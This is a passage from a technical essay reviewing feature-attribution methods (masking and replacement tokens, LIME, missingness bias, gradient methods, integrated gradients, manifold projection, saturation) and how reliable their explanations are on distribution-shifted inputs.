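- Slicing out: delete the word, which shortens the text.
- Marginalizing: have a second language model propose likely words and combine the classifier's predictions over them.

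They trained BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, with ten random seeds each on two tasks. In SST-2, the model judges whether a sentence from a film review is positive. In SNLI, it judges whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random and measured accuracy. They took lower accuracy as a sign that a replacement was more foreign to the model.

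The mask token and the attention mask did best. Zero vectors were up to 10.45 percentage points worse than mask tokens (for BERT on SST-2), and marginalizing was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

The mask token probably works well partly because BERT was pretrained to predict the words hidden by mask tokens, so it had processed the token many times before it was trained to classify sentences.

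The poor result for marginalizing is less convincing. For the other four methods, Hase and colleagues randomly masked each input ten times and took the majority prediction, but they used only one masking for marginalizing because it is slow. If a two-class model had an independent 70% chance of being right on each masked copy, a majority of ten would be right about 90% of the time. Predictions on real copies of one sentence are far from independent, so voting would help less, but it could still account for part of the gap. Accuracy also falls when a fill-in changes the meaning. If the second model turns "The film was wonderful" into "The film was dull", the classifier will get the original label wrong even though the new sentence is ordinary.

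### Training on masked copies

Hase and colleagues' remedy is to make masked inputs part of the training distribution by adding a masked copy of every training example, with the same label and 50% to 95% of its tokens removed. This lowered accuracy on ordinary test data by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. They measured accuracy on masked inputs only for BERT on SNLI, where it rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between replacement methods almost disappeared.

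Hase and colleagues argue that a masked input can keep its original label even when the mask hides the word that decided it, because the model learns to predict from the remaining evidence, given that some is missing. In the dictionary example, suppose the training data also includes lone mask tokens that keep the labels of the inputs they replaced, half of them positive. All three models should then give the mask token about 0.50, and "wonderful" would score 0.48 in each.

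After this training, the scores for "sluggish" are −0.20, 0.20 and 0, so they still depend on the seed. Training on masked copies prepares a model for missing features, but not for new ones. On a shifted case, the prediction can still be arbitrary even when the comparison point no longer is.

The retrained models often did worse on two standard tests of explanations. Sufficiency measures how much the model's confidence drops when given only the top-ranked words, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness measures how much it drops when those words are removed, so higher is better. Hase and colleagues included a method that tries up to 1,000 random sets of words and keeps the one with the best score. On SNLI, the method's sufficiency rose from −1.5 points with ordinary training to 15.4 with masked copies. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, its comprehensiveness fell from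 55.8 to 31.6.

The worse score may come from a better test. The −1.5 means that the ordinary models were on average slightly more confident with at least half of the text removed than with all of it. If a model responds arbitrarily to masked text, it will give some fragments an extreme probability by accident, and a search through 1,000 fragments will find them. After masked training, the model needs actual evidence to be confident, so good scores are harder to get.

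However, a worse score doesn't prove that a test has improved, because a noisy test would also give bad scores. The case for improvement rests on separate evidence that ordinary models handled masked text badly. The retrained model may also rely on different words, so part of the change in scores may reflect a real difference in what it computes. Not every score got worse; on SNLI, the sufficiency of integrated gradients improved from 43.8 to 32.9.

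The remedy requires retraining the model that will actually be used, since explanations of a retrained copy don't describe the original. The random masks used in training also differ from the ones explanation methods choose. According to Hase and colleagues, matching those masks exactly could make training take up to 1,000 times more computation.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Explanation-based Counterfactual Retraining(XCR)*, found a way to use chosen masks for images with less computation. A small network selects the most informative patches in a single pass, and the classifier then retrains on those patches and the full images. They report that the classifiers became more robust and better calibrated on corrupted images, a kind of transformed shift. This result is encouraging but concerns only the predictions. The selecting network learns from the true labels and ignores the classifier's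 outputs, so the patches it selects are informative in the training data but may not be the ones the classifier uses.

### Missingness bias

Hase and colleagues' argument is about arbitrary responses, but a model can also respond to a replacement in a way it has learned. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches of a flatworm photograph and gave the results to ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional image classifier. Depending on which patches they covered, it predicted a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling. It had presumably learned from real crosswords that a grid of black squares means a crossword, so the black patches added evidence for another class.

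Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias. Across many ImageNet photographs, black patches pushed the predictions towards a few unrelated classes, such as mazes and cartons. With a quarter of the image covered, most predictions had little to do with the picture.

This badly affected LIME. Jain and colleagues ran it on ResNet-50 with eight replacement colours, and the top-ranked patches for any two colours agreed hardly more often than randomly chosen ones. When they removed the patches LIME ranked highest for this model, the prediction changed no faster than when they removed random patches or those LIME ranked highest for a different model.

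Vision transformers can avoid the problem because they process an image as a set of patches and can run with some left out. When Jain and colleagues left patches out, a vision transformer mostly kept its predictions. Removing the patches LIME chose for that model changed its prediction faster than removing those LIME chose for the same architecture with another seed, which suggests that LIME's choices captured something specific to the model. LIME's explanations were also guaranteed to agree perfectly across colours, since no colour fills the gaps. Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half the patches blacked out also reduced the bias.

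Leaving patches out seems the best simple option for a shifted image, because it needs no replacement value and no second model. But the experiments don't show how well it works on shifted images. A transformer's prediction may survive the removal of patches because the remaining ones still show part of a familiar object, and a bird classifier given a picture of a sweet pepper has no familiar object to begin with. For a convolutional model, one can repeat the colour comparison on the shifted image. If the ranking changes with the colour, the scores provide little information about the image.

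In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) found the same bias in medical models. In one case, a vision transformer correctly detected a brain tumour in a full scan but predicted "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible. An occlusion method would score those patches as evidence for a tumour.

MCal leaves the model unchanged and corrects its outputs. If z is the list of raw outputs, one per class, MCal replaces it with Wz + b. It fits W and b so that the corrected prediction on a masked copy of an input matches the model's original prediction on the full input as often as possible. With two classes, W and b contain only six numbers in total.

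Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical datasets with a vision transformer, the language model Llama-3.1-8B and XGBoost, which combines decision trees. They report that MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining on masked inputs did. XGBoost's built-in handling of missing values made the bias worse on two datasets.

The bias measure compares how often the model predicts each class before and after masking. A model that changed ten tumour predictions to "healthy" and ten healthy ones to "tumour" would therefore count as unbiased. But MCal also improved accuracy on masked inputs, so it does more than correct the totals. Its success is surprising for such a simple correction, and supports the claim that the bias is often superficial.

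The correction depends heavily on the old data, though. Suppose black patches push the model towards "healthy" on scans from the hospital that supplied the training data, so MCal learns to push back towards "tumour". If the patches have no such effect on images from another hospital's scanner, MCal will introduce a bias. Sridhar and colleagues mention shifted inputs only as a possible extension.

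### Mask tokens in language models

Words may not be easy to remove from the inputs of the models behind today's chatbots, which learn by predicting the next word and lack BERT's extensive training on mask tokens. Jain and colleagues wrote that words, unlike parts of an image, are easy to remove. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested replacements on Gemma-2b, a small next-word model. In SST-2 sentences, they replaced the 10% to 50% of tokens that an attribution method ranked highest. They counted an altered sentence as out-of-distribution if the model gave it a lower probability than 99% of ordinary sentences.

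The table shows the share of such copies for the version of Gemma-2b that follows instructions. Each range covers three attribution methods.

| Replacement | Out-of-distribution copies |
|---|---|
| New words from an editor model | 1–11% |
| Deletion | 20–81% |
| Attention mask | 63–81% |
| Mask token | 93–99% |
| Unknown-word token | 97–100% |

Mask tokens and attention masks were the two best choices for BERT, but here they did far worse than newly written words. For a version of Gemma-2b fine-tuned on SST-2, no replacement produced more than about 2% out-of-distribution copies. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take this to mean that fine-tuned models are more resilient. But they also cite evidence that fine-tuning erodes the general knowledge of language that a model needs to recognise odd text, so the low rate may instead mean that the fine-tuned model has become poor at detecting such text.

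They also ranked attribution methods by faithfulness. For the instruction-following model, the ranking stayed similar across editor models but changed a lot among the other replacements. The choice of replacement could therefore change which method ranks as most faithful.

Researchers still use all of these replacements:

- *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) both write "[MASK]" into the prompt.
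- *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses attention masks on up to 20% of the tokens.
- *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that take both images and text, blurs image regions and replaces words with padding tokens.

The two papers that use "[MASK]" state that it introduces no out-of-distribution artifacts. The Gemma-2b results are a good reason to check this for each model, although they come from one small model, and the training data of newer models probably includes many texts about BERT that contain "[MASK]". Blurring removes only part of the information, because it leaves coarse shapes and colours in place. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) sensibly advises comparing deletion scores only when they come from the same kind of replacement.

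### Generated replacements

New words from an editor model were the most natural inputs for Gemma-2b, but they add information as well as remove it. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh give the editor a target label, and an attribution method counts as more faithful if the editor needs to rewrite fewer tokens to reach that label. In the car review from earlier, an editor given a negative target can replace "comfortable" with "awful", whether or not the classifier relied on "comfortable". The test may therefore reward a method for finding places where a strong word fits.

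Another approach is to replace words with specific alternatives. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) used pairs of statements that differ in a few words, one sensible and one illogical. Swapping those words reversed Gemma-2's answer. Adding random noise to them instead left the two answers about equally probable, which suggests that the noise had spoiled the whole input. Swaps are a cleaner test, but each input needs a suitable counterpart, and shifted inputs will rarely have one.

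For images, a generative model can fill in the removed region. In *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?*, Yashwante, Abrahamyan and colleagues (2026) used diffusion models to reconstruct hidden regions and had other models caption the results. Captions tended to be worse when the reconstruction was less accurate, and flaws in the reconstruction also changed the captioning models' internal activity. Defects in a generated patch can therefore affect a model's prediction.

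On a shifted input, a generator trained on the old data has to extrapolate too, as conditional removal did in the farmhouse example. Suppose a bird classifier and a generator were both trained on photographs without bird feeders, and we want to explain the classifier's prediction for a sparrow on a plastic feeder. If we remove the feeder, the generator will probably put a branch in its place. The edited photograph is then an ordinary picture of a sparrow, and the change in the prediction is a useful estimate of the feeder's effect.

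If we remove the sparrow's head instead, the generator has to complete a scene unlike any in its training data. If we use LIME, which hides several regions at once, the feeder will disappear from many of the copies. Those copies are ordinary pictures again, so the scores will partly reflect how the classifier treats sparrows on branches.

### Weighting copies by how normal they look

As the previous section described, Qiu and colleagues multiply the classifier's probability for each copy by an "inlier score", s. To compute it, a separate network measures how similar an image is to its closest class, which we can call h. The score of a copy is

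s = (h(copy) − h(grey)) / (h(original) − h(grey))

where "grey" is a completely grey image. They set s to 1 for any copy with at least the original's similarity, and to 0 for any copy with no more than the grey image's.

RISE adds up random masks weighted by the classifier's probabilities, so multiplying those probabilities by s reduces the influence of unfamiliar copies, as intended. In occlusion, the corrected score of a region is the original probability minus s times the copy's probability, so a lower s raises the score. Suppose the classifier gives 0.90 both before and after we cover a patch of background with a grey square. The patch made no difference, but if the square makes the copy look unusual and s is 0.5, the patch gets a score of 0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45, which comes entirely from the copy's unfamiliarity.

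The results for RISE were mixed. Qiu and colleagues measured the deletion score by tracking the predicted probability as they removed the top-ranked pixels. The score improved by 1% to 3% on ImageNet, but on VOC, a smaller collection of photographs, it got worse by 13% for one classifier and 29% for the other. Two measures of how well the maps matched the object's location on VOC improved slightly for the first classifier and got slightly worse for the second. Only a modified deletion score improved for both classifiers, and it favours the new method because it multiplies the probabilities by the same inlier score. Volunteers also preferred the new maps, but that is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness.

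The formula becomes unreliable for a shifted image. Suppose an ordinary photograph has a similarity of 0.80 and the grey image 0.30. A difference of 0.03 in similarity between two copies changes s by 0.06. For a sweet pepper with a similarity of 0.35, the same difference changes s by 0.6, so tiny fluctuations determine which copies count. If the pepper's similarity is 0.25, below that of the grey image, a copy at 0.27 meets the conditions for both s = 1 and s = 0.

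Comparing every copy with typical training images instead of with the original would avoid this. All the pepper's copies would then probably get low scores, so the reader could at least see that the classifier is handling an image unlike its training data. But the similarity measure was also trained on the old data, and a shifted image may resemble a known class by chance.

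## Gradients away from the training data

Computing the plain gradient doesn't involve altering the input, so it requires no replacement values for missing features. As Zhang and colleagues note, one forward and one backward pass give the slope of a network's output with respect to every feature. However, the method requires access to the model's parameters and works only on differentiable models, which rules out decision trees.

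A network's gradient at an input is exact, however unfamiliar the input is. But the training data may not determine the gradient there, so an equally accurate network could have a completely different one. People also usually want to know why the model made a prediction, and the gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to the input, which is often a poor guide to that.

### Four gradient methods

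Let f be the output we are explaining, x the input and b a baseline. Three of the methods give feature i the following scores:

- Plain gradient: ∂f/∂xᵢ at the input x.
- Gradient times input: xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ.
- Integrated gradients: (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + t(x − b))/∂xᵢ dt. As t goes from 0 to 1, the point moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, so the integral is the average slope along that line.

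In the flat-price model from the first section, the plain gradient is €3,000 for area and €20,000 for the park. The park looks more important only because a park is a bigger unit than a square metre. For a 50-square-metre flat, gradient times input is €150,000 for area and €20,000 for the park.

For the model x₁x₂, integrated gradients give different attributions from the plain gradient and gradient times input. At (1, 1), the plain gradient and gradient times input both give each feature 1, for a total of 2, although the prediction is 1. On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both features equal t, so each partial derivative is also t and averages ½. Integrated gradients therefore give each feature ½, for a total of 1.

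The fourth method, Grad-CAM, explains convolutional image classifiers. It uses the output of the last convolutional layer, a stack of grids called feature maps. If Aᵏ is the k-th feature map and αₖ is the average of ∂f/∂Aᵏ over all its positions, the Grad-CAM map is ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) notes that the result is coarse. In ResNet-50, the grid has 7 by 7 cells for a 224-by-224-pixel image. Each cell corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide, although its value can also depend on pixels well outside that square.

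Plain gradients of image classifiers tend to look like noise. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) attribute this to sharp transitions in the networks, which sometimes rely on individual pixels. They argue that Grad-CAM produces smoother maps by explaining a simplified stand-in for the network, which makes the maps less faithful. A noisy map may therefore be more accurate than a smooth one.

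### Slopes that the training data leave open

The models f = x₁ and k = 11x₁ − 10x₂ from the section on removing features agree wherever x₁ = x₂. Suppose the training data contain many values but always have x₁ = x₂. The gradient of f is (1, 0) and that of k is (11, −10), the same as their Shapley values at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero. Raising both features by 0.1 raises both predictions by 0.1, and any model that fits the data must share that slope. The data don't constrain the slope when the features move in opposite directions, so raising x₁ by 0.1 while lowering x₂ by 0.1 raises f by 0.1 and k by 2.1.

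We can remove the unconstrained part by projecting the gradient onto the line x₁ = x₂, which keeps only its component along (1, 1). For f, the projection is ½(1 + 0) × (1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5). For k, it is ½(11 − 10) × (1, 1), which is also (0.5, 0.5).

Images have far more pixels than ways to vary while still looking like images, so most directions in pixel space lead away from realistic images. Researchers call the set of realistic inputs the data manifold. Its tangent space at an input consists of the directions in which the input can change slightly and stay realistic. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) prove in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that for every classifier there is another with the same outputs on the whole manifold and gradients that match almost any chosen target. If the manifold has d dimensions and the input has D features, the mean squared difference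 from the target is at most d/D, after suitable rescaling.

They also trained such twins for small images of digits, clothes and everyday objects. The explanations took the shape of the number 42, even on test images, while accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. One manipulated network distorted the explanations from the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although the proof does not cover integrated gradients.

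Ordinary training can leave much of a network's gradient outside the tangent space, which contains the directions in which the data vary. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) generated handwritten digits that varied in exactly 10 directions within a space of 1,024 pixels. They then projected each gradient onto the tangent space and divided the length of the projection by the length of the full gradient. A random vector would score about √(10/1,024) ≈ 0.1, and the gradients of a normally trained network averaged 0.31. A gradient with a score of 0.31 has less than a tenth of its squared length (0.31² ≈ 0.096) in the tangent space.

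High accuracy does not guarantee that a classifier's gradients lie in the tangent space of the data manifold. Bordt and colleagues construct a classification problem on which a classifier makes no test errors, yet nearly half its gradients are at right angles to the tangent space and nearly half lie in it. In their digit experiment, the gradients moved towards the tangent space early in training, then away from it as the network fitted the labels more closely.

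Even along the manifold, a finite dataset constrains a model's values better than its slopes. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) illustrates this by adding a tiny, high-frequency sine wave to a model's loss, the quantity that training minimises. The same can be done to any output. For example, adding 0.001 × sin(10,000x) to the function x changes no value by more than 0.001, but the slope, which was 1 everywhere, now ranges from −9 to 11.

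Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues found in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) that the gradients of real networks can change this easily. They kept the network fixed and altered the input, for example changing a photograph of a dog almost invisibly until its explanation looked like that of a cat photograph. This worked for six explanation methods on 100 images each, without changing any classification. They attribute this to the curvature of the surfaces on which the network's output is constant. The gradient is perpendicular to such a surface, so where the surface bends sharply, a small step along it changes the gradient's direction a lot.

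ReLU networks, which apply the function max(0, u), have kinks where this curvature is unbounded. Dombrowski and colleagues replace max(0, u) with the smooth function (1/β)log(1 + e^(βu)). They prove that the normalised gradient changes between two points on a surface of equal output by at most βC times the distance between them along that surface, where C depends on the network's weights. With β around 1, the explanations of altered images largely returned to the original explanations. But the original network made the prediction, so the smoothed network's gradients could be more stable but less faithful to it.

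### What projection discards on a shifted input

Anders and colleagues propose projecting gradients onto the tangent space of the data manifold to defend against manipulation. Models that agree on the whole manifold have identical projected gradients, because these depend only on the models' outputs there. In their loan example, a bank's model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1, on comparable scales. To hide this, the bank adds the tax each applicant pays as a third input. If everyone pays 40% of their income, 0.4 × income − tax is always zero, so adding 1,000 times this quantity to the model changes no decision. It does change the gradient from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1,000), which makes gender look irrelevant. Projection turns both gradients into about (0.9, 0.09, 0.03), which exposes the discrimination.

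If the tax rate falls to 30%, the hidden term for an applicant with a scaled income of 1 becomes 1,000 × (0.4 − 0.3) = 100, which is much larger than the 0.9 for gender. The raw gradient was misleading before the change, but it now correctly shows that income and tax drive the model. If the bank still computes the projected gradient from the old data, it will continue to show gender as the main factor.

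The same thing happens to f and k at (1, 0). The nearest point on the training line is (0.5, 0.5), where both models predict 0.5. Moving from there to (1, 0) changes the features by (0.5, −0.5), which is at right angles to the line. The raw gradients give increases of 0.5 for f and 10.5 for k, which match the models' actual predictions of 1 and 11 at (1, 0). The projected gradient gives no change for either model, because projection removes exactly the part of the gradient that responds to the shift.

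A shift along the line doesn't cause this problem. At (3, 3), which is beyond any value in training, both models predict 3, and the projected gradient accounts for the whole difference from the old cases. The effect of a shift therefore depends on whether the new cases still follow the old pattern.

A further practical obstacle is that the tangent space exists only at points on the manifold. Anders and colleagues estimate it by fitting a plane through an input and its nearest training cases, or by training an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. A photograph of a sweet pepper has no near neighbours among bird photographs, and an autoencoder trained on birds would give the tangent space of whatever bird-like image it reconstructed from the pepper. The autoencoder method is also slow, taking about 48 hours on four graphics processors for a collection of small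 photographs.

Bordt and colleagues go further and argue that a component outside the tangent space is not an explanation, even if the model responds strongly to it. Their evidence mostly concerns plausibility and the data. In a user study, people judged attributions closer to the tangent space to be more structured. In a second test, the researchers removed the top-ranked pixels, retrained the network and measured how far accuracy fell. On the generated digits, ranking pixels by the tangent space alone beat all the explanation methods. That ranking was made without using the network, so it cannot be faithful to the network, and the test must have measured something about the data. The researchers acknowledge that even a random vector in the tangent space looks structured, and therefore treat alignment as necessary for an explanation but not sufficient.

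For shifted inputs, I don't think it is necessary either. It is better to report the projected gradient and the discarded part separately. A large discarded part is a sign that the model will respond strongly, and perhaps arbitrarily, if the old pattern breaks.

### Saturation

A gradient can also mislead when the data have determined the model well. Suppose a classifier with two classes computes a score z, called a logit, and turns it into a probability p = s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). By the chain rule,

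dp/dx = p(1 − p) × dz/dx

At z = 0, p is 0.5 and the factor p(1 − p) is 0.25. At z = 8, p is 0.9997 and the factor is about 0.0003. The probability has saturated, meaning it is so close to 1 that small changes in any feature hardly affect it. If one feature contributed 6 of the 8 units and another contributed 2, gradient times input gives them attributions of about 0.002 and 0.0007, even though they are why the model is almost certain.

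Integrated gradients were designed to avoid this problem. On a straight path from z = 0 to z = 8, they divide the rise in probability from 0.5 to 0.9997 in proportion to the contributions, giving about 0.375 and 0.125. But the probability already reaches 0.98 halfway along the path, so about 96% of the total score comes from the half nearer the baseline, where an image classifier's input would be a very dark copy of the picture.

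Saturation also complicates comparisons between ordinary and shifted inputs. If a shift lowers z from 8 to 2, the factor rises from 0.0003 to 0.105, and every probability gradient becomes about 300 times larger even if dz/dx stays the same. This could look like a sudden loss of stability even though only the model's confidence has changed.

With two classes, the factor is the same for every feature, so their ranking survives. With more classes, it may not. If zⱼ is the logit of class j and pⱼ its probability, the gradient of the probability of class i is

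∇pᵢ = pᵢ Σⱼ pⱼ(∇zᵢ − ∇zⱼ)

Each rival class contributes in proportion to its probability. Imagine a bird classifier with two features, a brown back and a thick beak, and these logit gradients:

| Class | Brown back | Thick beak |
|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | 2 | 3 |
| Greenfinch | 0 | 3 |
| Thrush | 2 | 0 |

For a bird with probabilities of 0.90 sparrow, 0.09 greenfinch and 0.01 thrush, the gradient of the sparrow probability is 0.9 × [0.09 × (2, 0) + 0.01 × (0, 3)] ≈ (0.16, 0.03). The brown back ranks first because it distinguishes a sparrow from a greenfinch. If we swap the probabilities of the two rivals, the gradient becomes about (0.02, 0.24) and the beak ranks first. The sparrow's logit gradient is (2, 3) and its probability is 0.90 in both cases.

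### Explaining the logit or the probability

Researchers usually explain the logit, which does not saturate. But Srinivas and Fleuret point out that its gradient is also arbitrary. Adding the same function of the input to every class's logit can completely change the gradients without changing the probabilities, which depend only on differences between logits.

In the bird example, adding five times the brown-back feature to every logit changes the sparrow's gradient from (2, 3) to (7, 3). The top feature changes from the beak to the back, but the classifier's probabilities stay the same for every bird. Grad-CAM has the same weakness. In ResNet-50, each class's logit is a weighted sum of averaged feature maps plus a constant, so adding the same weights to every class changes the Grad-CAM maps but not the predictions.

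The models f and k agreed on the training data but disagreed elsewhere, whereas here the probabilities agree on every input, so no shifted input could reveal a difference.

Logit gradients still often highlight sensible parts of an image. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because training also teaches a classifier something about what images of each class look like. We can read the logit of "sparrow" as the logarithm of how common an image would be among sparrow images, up to a constant. Its gradient then shows which changes would make the image more typical of a sparrow, and these may not be the changes that distinguish a sparrow from a greenfinch.

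They tested this on CIFAR-100 by training some versions of an 18-layer network to match the distribution of images better and one to match it worse. The better-matched networks had cleaner gradients, and replacing the pixels those gradients ranked as least relevant reduced accuracy less. Their gradients were also better than the ordinary network's own gradients at finding pixels the ordinary network could do without, which is strange because another model's gradients contain no direct information about what the ordinary network computed. The most likely reason is that the better-matched gradients located the object, and most classifiers can do without some of the background. This result supports the hypothesis about image structure more than it supports using gradients as explanations.

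Srinivas and Fleuret advise against logit gradients. A simpler remedy is to explain the difference between two logits. For sparrow against greenfinch, it is (2, 3) − (0, 3) = (2, 0), and anything added to both logits cancels out. The difference does not saturate either, and explaining it shows specifically why the model favours sparrow over greenfinch. In a model with two classes, z is already such a difference. It still has the problem of undetermined slopes, though, as f and k do.

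### Far from the data

Inputs far from the training data can have very stable gradients. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied what happens when an input x is multiplied by an ever larger number α, so that αx moves outward along the ray from zero through x.

A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear, apart from a constant, within each. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can never return to it. Since there are finitely many, the ray must eventually enter a region and stay there for good. From then on, the logit of class j is

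zⱼ(αx) = α(vⱼ · x) + aⱼ

where the vector vⱼ and the number aⱼ no longer change. The gradient of the logit is simply vⱼ. If class i has the largest vᵢ · x, its probability is

pᵢ(αx) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp[α(vⱼ − vᵢ) · x + aⱼ − aᵢ])

with the sum over all other classes j. Every (vⱼ − vᵢ) · x is negative, so each exponential shrinks towards zero as α grows and the probability approaches 1. The only exceptions are ties for the largest slope, which Hein and colleagues show to be negligible unless two classes have exactly the same vector.

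Suppose the difference between two classes' logits in the last region is 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂ − 1. The table shows points along the ray through (1, 1).

| Input | Confidence | Gradient of the logit difference | Gradient times input | Gradient of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 0.65 | (0.5, 0.3) | (1, 0.6) | (0.11, 0.07) |
| (5, 5) | 0.95 | (0.5, 0.3) | (2.5, 1.5) | (0.02, 0.01) |
| (10, 10) | 0.999 | (0.5, 0.3) | (5, 3) | (0.0005, 0.0003) |

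Far from the training data, the logit gradient is both stable and faithful, because it doesn't change under small changes to the input and exactly describes the network's local slope. The predicted probability is also close to 1, although the network had no training data there. Another training run could well produce different slopes in its outermost region, and these would be just as stable. Comparing several networks can therefore reveal that the gradient depends on the training run, which repeated tests on one network would miss.

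Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor needed was 1.5 for a network trained on digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, which contains images of ten kinds of object. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a fixed number, cannot prevent this high confidence because the differences between the logits keep growing as the factor increases.

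Pixel values have a fixed range, so an image cannot be scaled up without limit and the theorem does not apply to images directly. But when Hein and colleagues forced the scaled noise back into the permitted range, normally trained networks still gave more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the images. Table columns such as income or distance may have no upper limit. The theorem also does not cover transformers, because their attention layers multiply quantities computed from the input and so are not linear within regions.

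Radial basis function networks avoid this problem. They calculate each logit from the input's distance to the training cases, and each case's influence fades rapidly with distance. Hein and colleagues prove that far from the data, the confidence of these networks falls towards an equal split between classes. Their logit gradients also shrink towards zero, because every term in the gradient contains the same fading factor. The combination of stable explanations and high confidence far from the data is therefore a property of ReLU networks, not of all classifiers.

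### The path of integrated gradients

Integrated gradients adds up slopes at many points along a path, so its result depends on where those points lie. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) explain in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* that the slope is constant within each linear region of a ReLU network. The method therefore sums the slopes of the regions the path crosses, each weighted by the length of the path inside it. Some of those regions may have little to do with the input being explained.

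The farmhouse has 300 square metres and lies 40 kilometres from a station. Suppose the baseline is a flat of 60 square metres one kilometre from a station, and no home in the training data is more than five kilometres from one. The path from the flat to the farmhouse leaves the data after about a tenth of its length. The rest runs through homes such as one of 180 square metres at 20.5 kilometres, where the training data did not constrain the model's slopes.

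Depending on extrapolation does not make the scores wrong, since the model's predicted price for the farmhouse depends on the same extrapolation. The scores add up to the difference between the two predicted prices whatever the path, but the path determines how that difference is divided among the features. In the model that multiplies x₁ and x₂, the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives each feature ½, while a path that raises x₁ before x₂ gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1.

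Integrated gradients can depend on how a model behaves away from the data even when the path stays on the data. The straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) follows the line x₁ = x₂, yet integrated gradients give (1, 0) for f and (11, −10) for k. Each score uses the slope for one feature with the other held fixed, and changing one feature alone moves the input off the line.

For an input far out on a ray, integrated gradients lose most of the benefit of averaging gradients along a path. Suppose the baseline is zero, the ray enters its last linear region at α = 5, and the input lies at α = 100. Then 95% of the path is in that region, so the scores are close to gradient times input. In a ReLU network without bias terms, the gradient is the same along the entire ray, and the two methods agree exactly. Zhang and colleagues report a result by Ancona and colleagues that DeepLIFT and a version of layer-wise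 relevance propagation, which both pass scores backwards through the network, also reduce to gradient times input in such networks. Agreement among the four methods would therefore not independently confirm the scores.

The baseline can change the scores even more visibly. The factor xᵢ − bᵢ is zero for any feature that equals its baseline, so with a black image as the baseline, a blackbird's black feathers score zero, however much the classifier relies on them. With a white baseline, the feathers can get nonzero scores, but any white snow around the bird scores zero. A classifier moved from daytime to night-time photographs would receive many more dark pixels, and a black baseline would hide most of their influence.

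Wang and colleagues avoid a fixed baseline by using the nearest input they can find that the model classifies differently. This keeps the path short and focuses the attribution on why the input falls on its side of the decision boundary. They report sharper maps that better match the object's marked location, which is evidence of plausibility. The method seems promising for shifted inputs because it doesn't require a typical training image. But finding the truly nearest such input is computationally intractable for large networks, so the baseline depends on the search algorithms and how long they run.

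### Do robustly trained models have better gradients?

Adversarial training teaches a network to resist small input changes chosen to cause mistakes. It also makes the network's gradients look much better. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) found a correlation of about +0.56 between the gradient maps of robust networks and the edges in the image, compared with −0.45 for an ordinary network. A map that traces edges is easier to read, but tracing edges does little to show that the map is faithful.

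Adversarial training raised the share of the gradient in the tangent space from 0.31 to 0.68 in Bordt and colleagues' digit experiment, and raised it on their other datasets too. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas and Bordt, 2023) suggests this happens because robust models respond less to changes that leave the data manifold than to changes along it.

The two-feature example shows how this differs from projection. The model m = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ agrees with f and k on the training line, and its raw gradient is already (0.5, 0.5). Projection gives f and k this explanation without changing how they behave, whereas replacing them with m makes the explanation true. At (1, 0), m predicts 0.5, the same as at the nearest point on the line, so it ignores the shift. Whether that is desirable depends on the task. If x₁ alone determines the outcome, m's prediction is wrong, and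 its gradient faithfully shows why.

Wang and colleagues found that gradients in robust networks were also closer to the direction of the nearest decision boundary. On ImageNet, the average distance between the gradient vector and the vector for that direction fell from 8.48 in an ordinary network to 0.41 in a robust one. Two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so Wang and colleagues evidently did not scale the gradients to equal length. Robust networks tend to have smaller gradients, which would reduce the distance even if the directions stayed the same.

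*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) claims that adversarial training also protects gradients from the arbitrary changes that Srinivas and Fleuret described, because the adversarial loss depends on the gradients. This is true for gradients of the loss but not for gradients of a single logit. Adding the same function to every logit leaves the loss unchanged on every image, including the altered images used in adversarial training. A robust network's logit gradients can therefore be changed just as arbitrarily, so it is still better to explain a difference between logits than a single logit.

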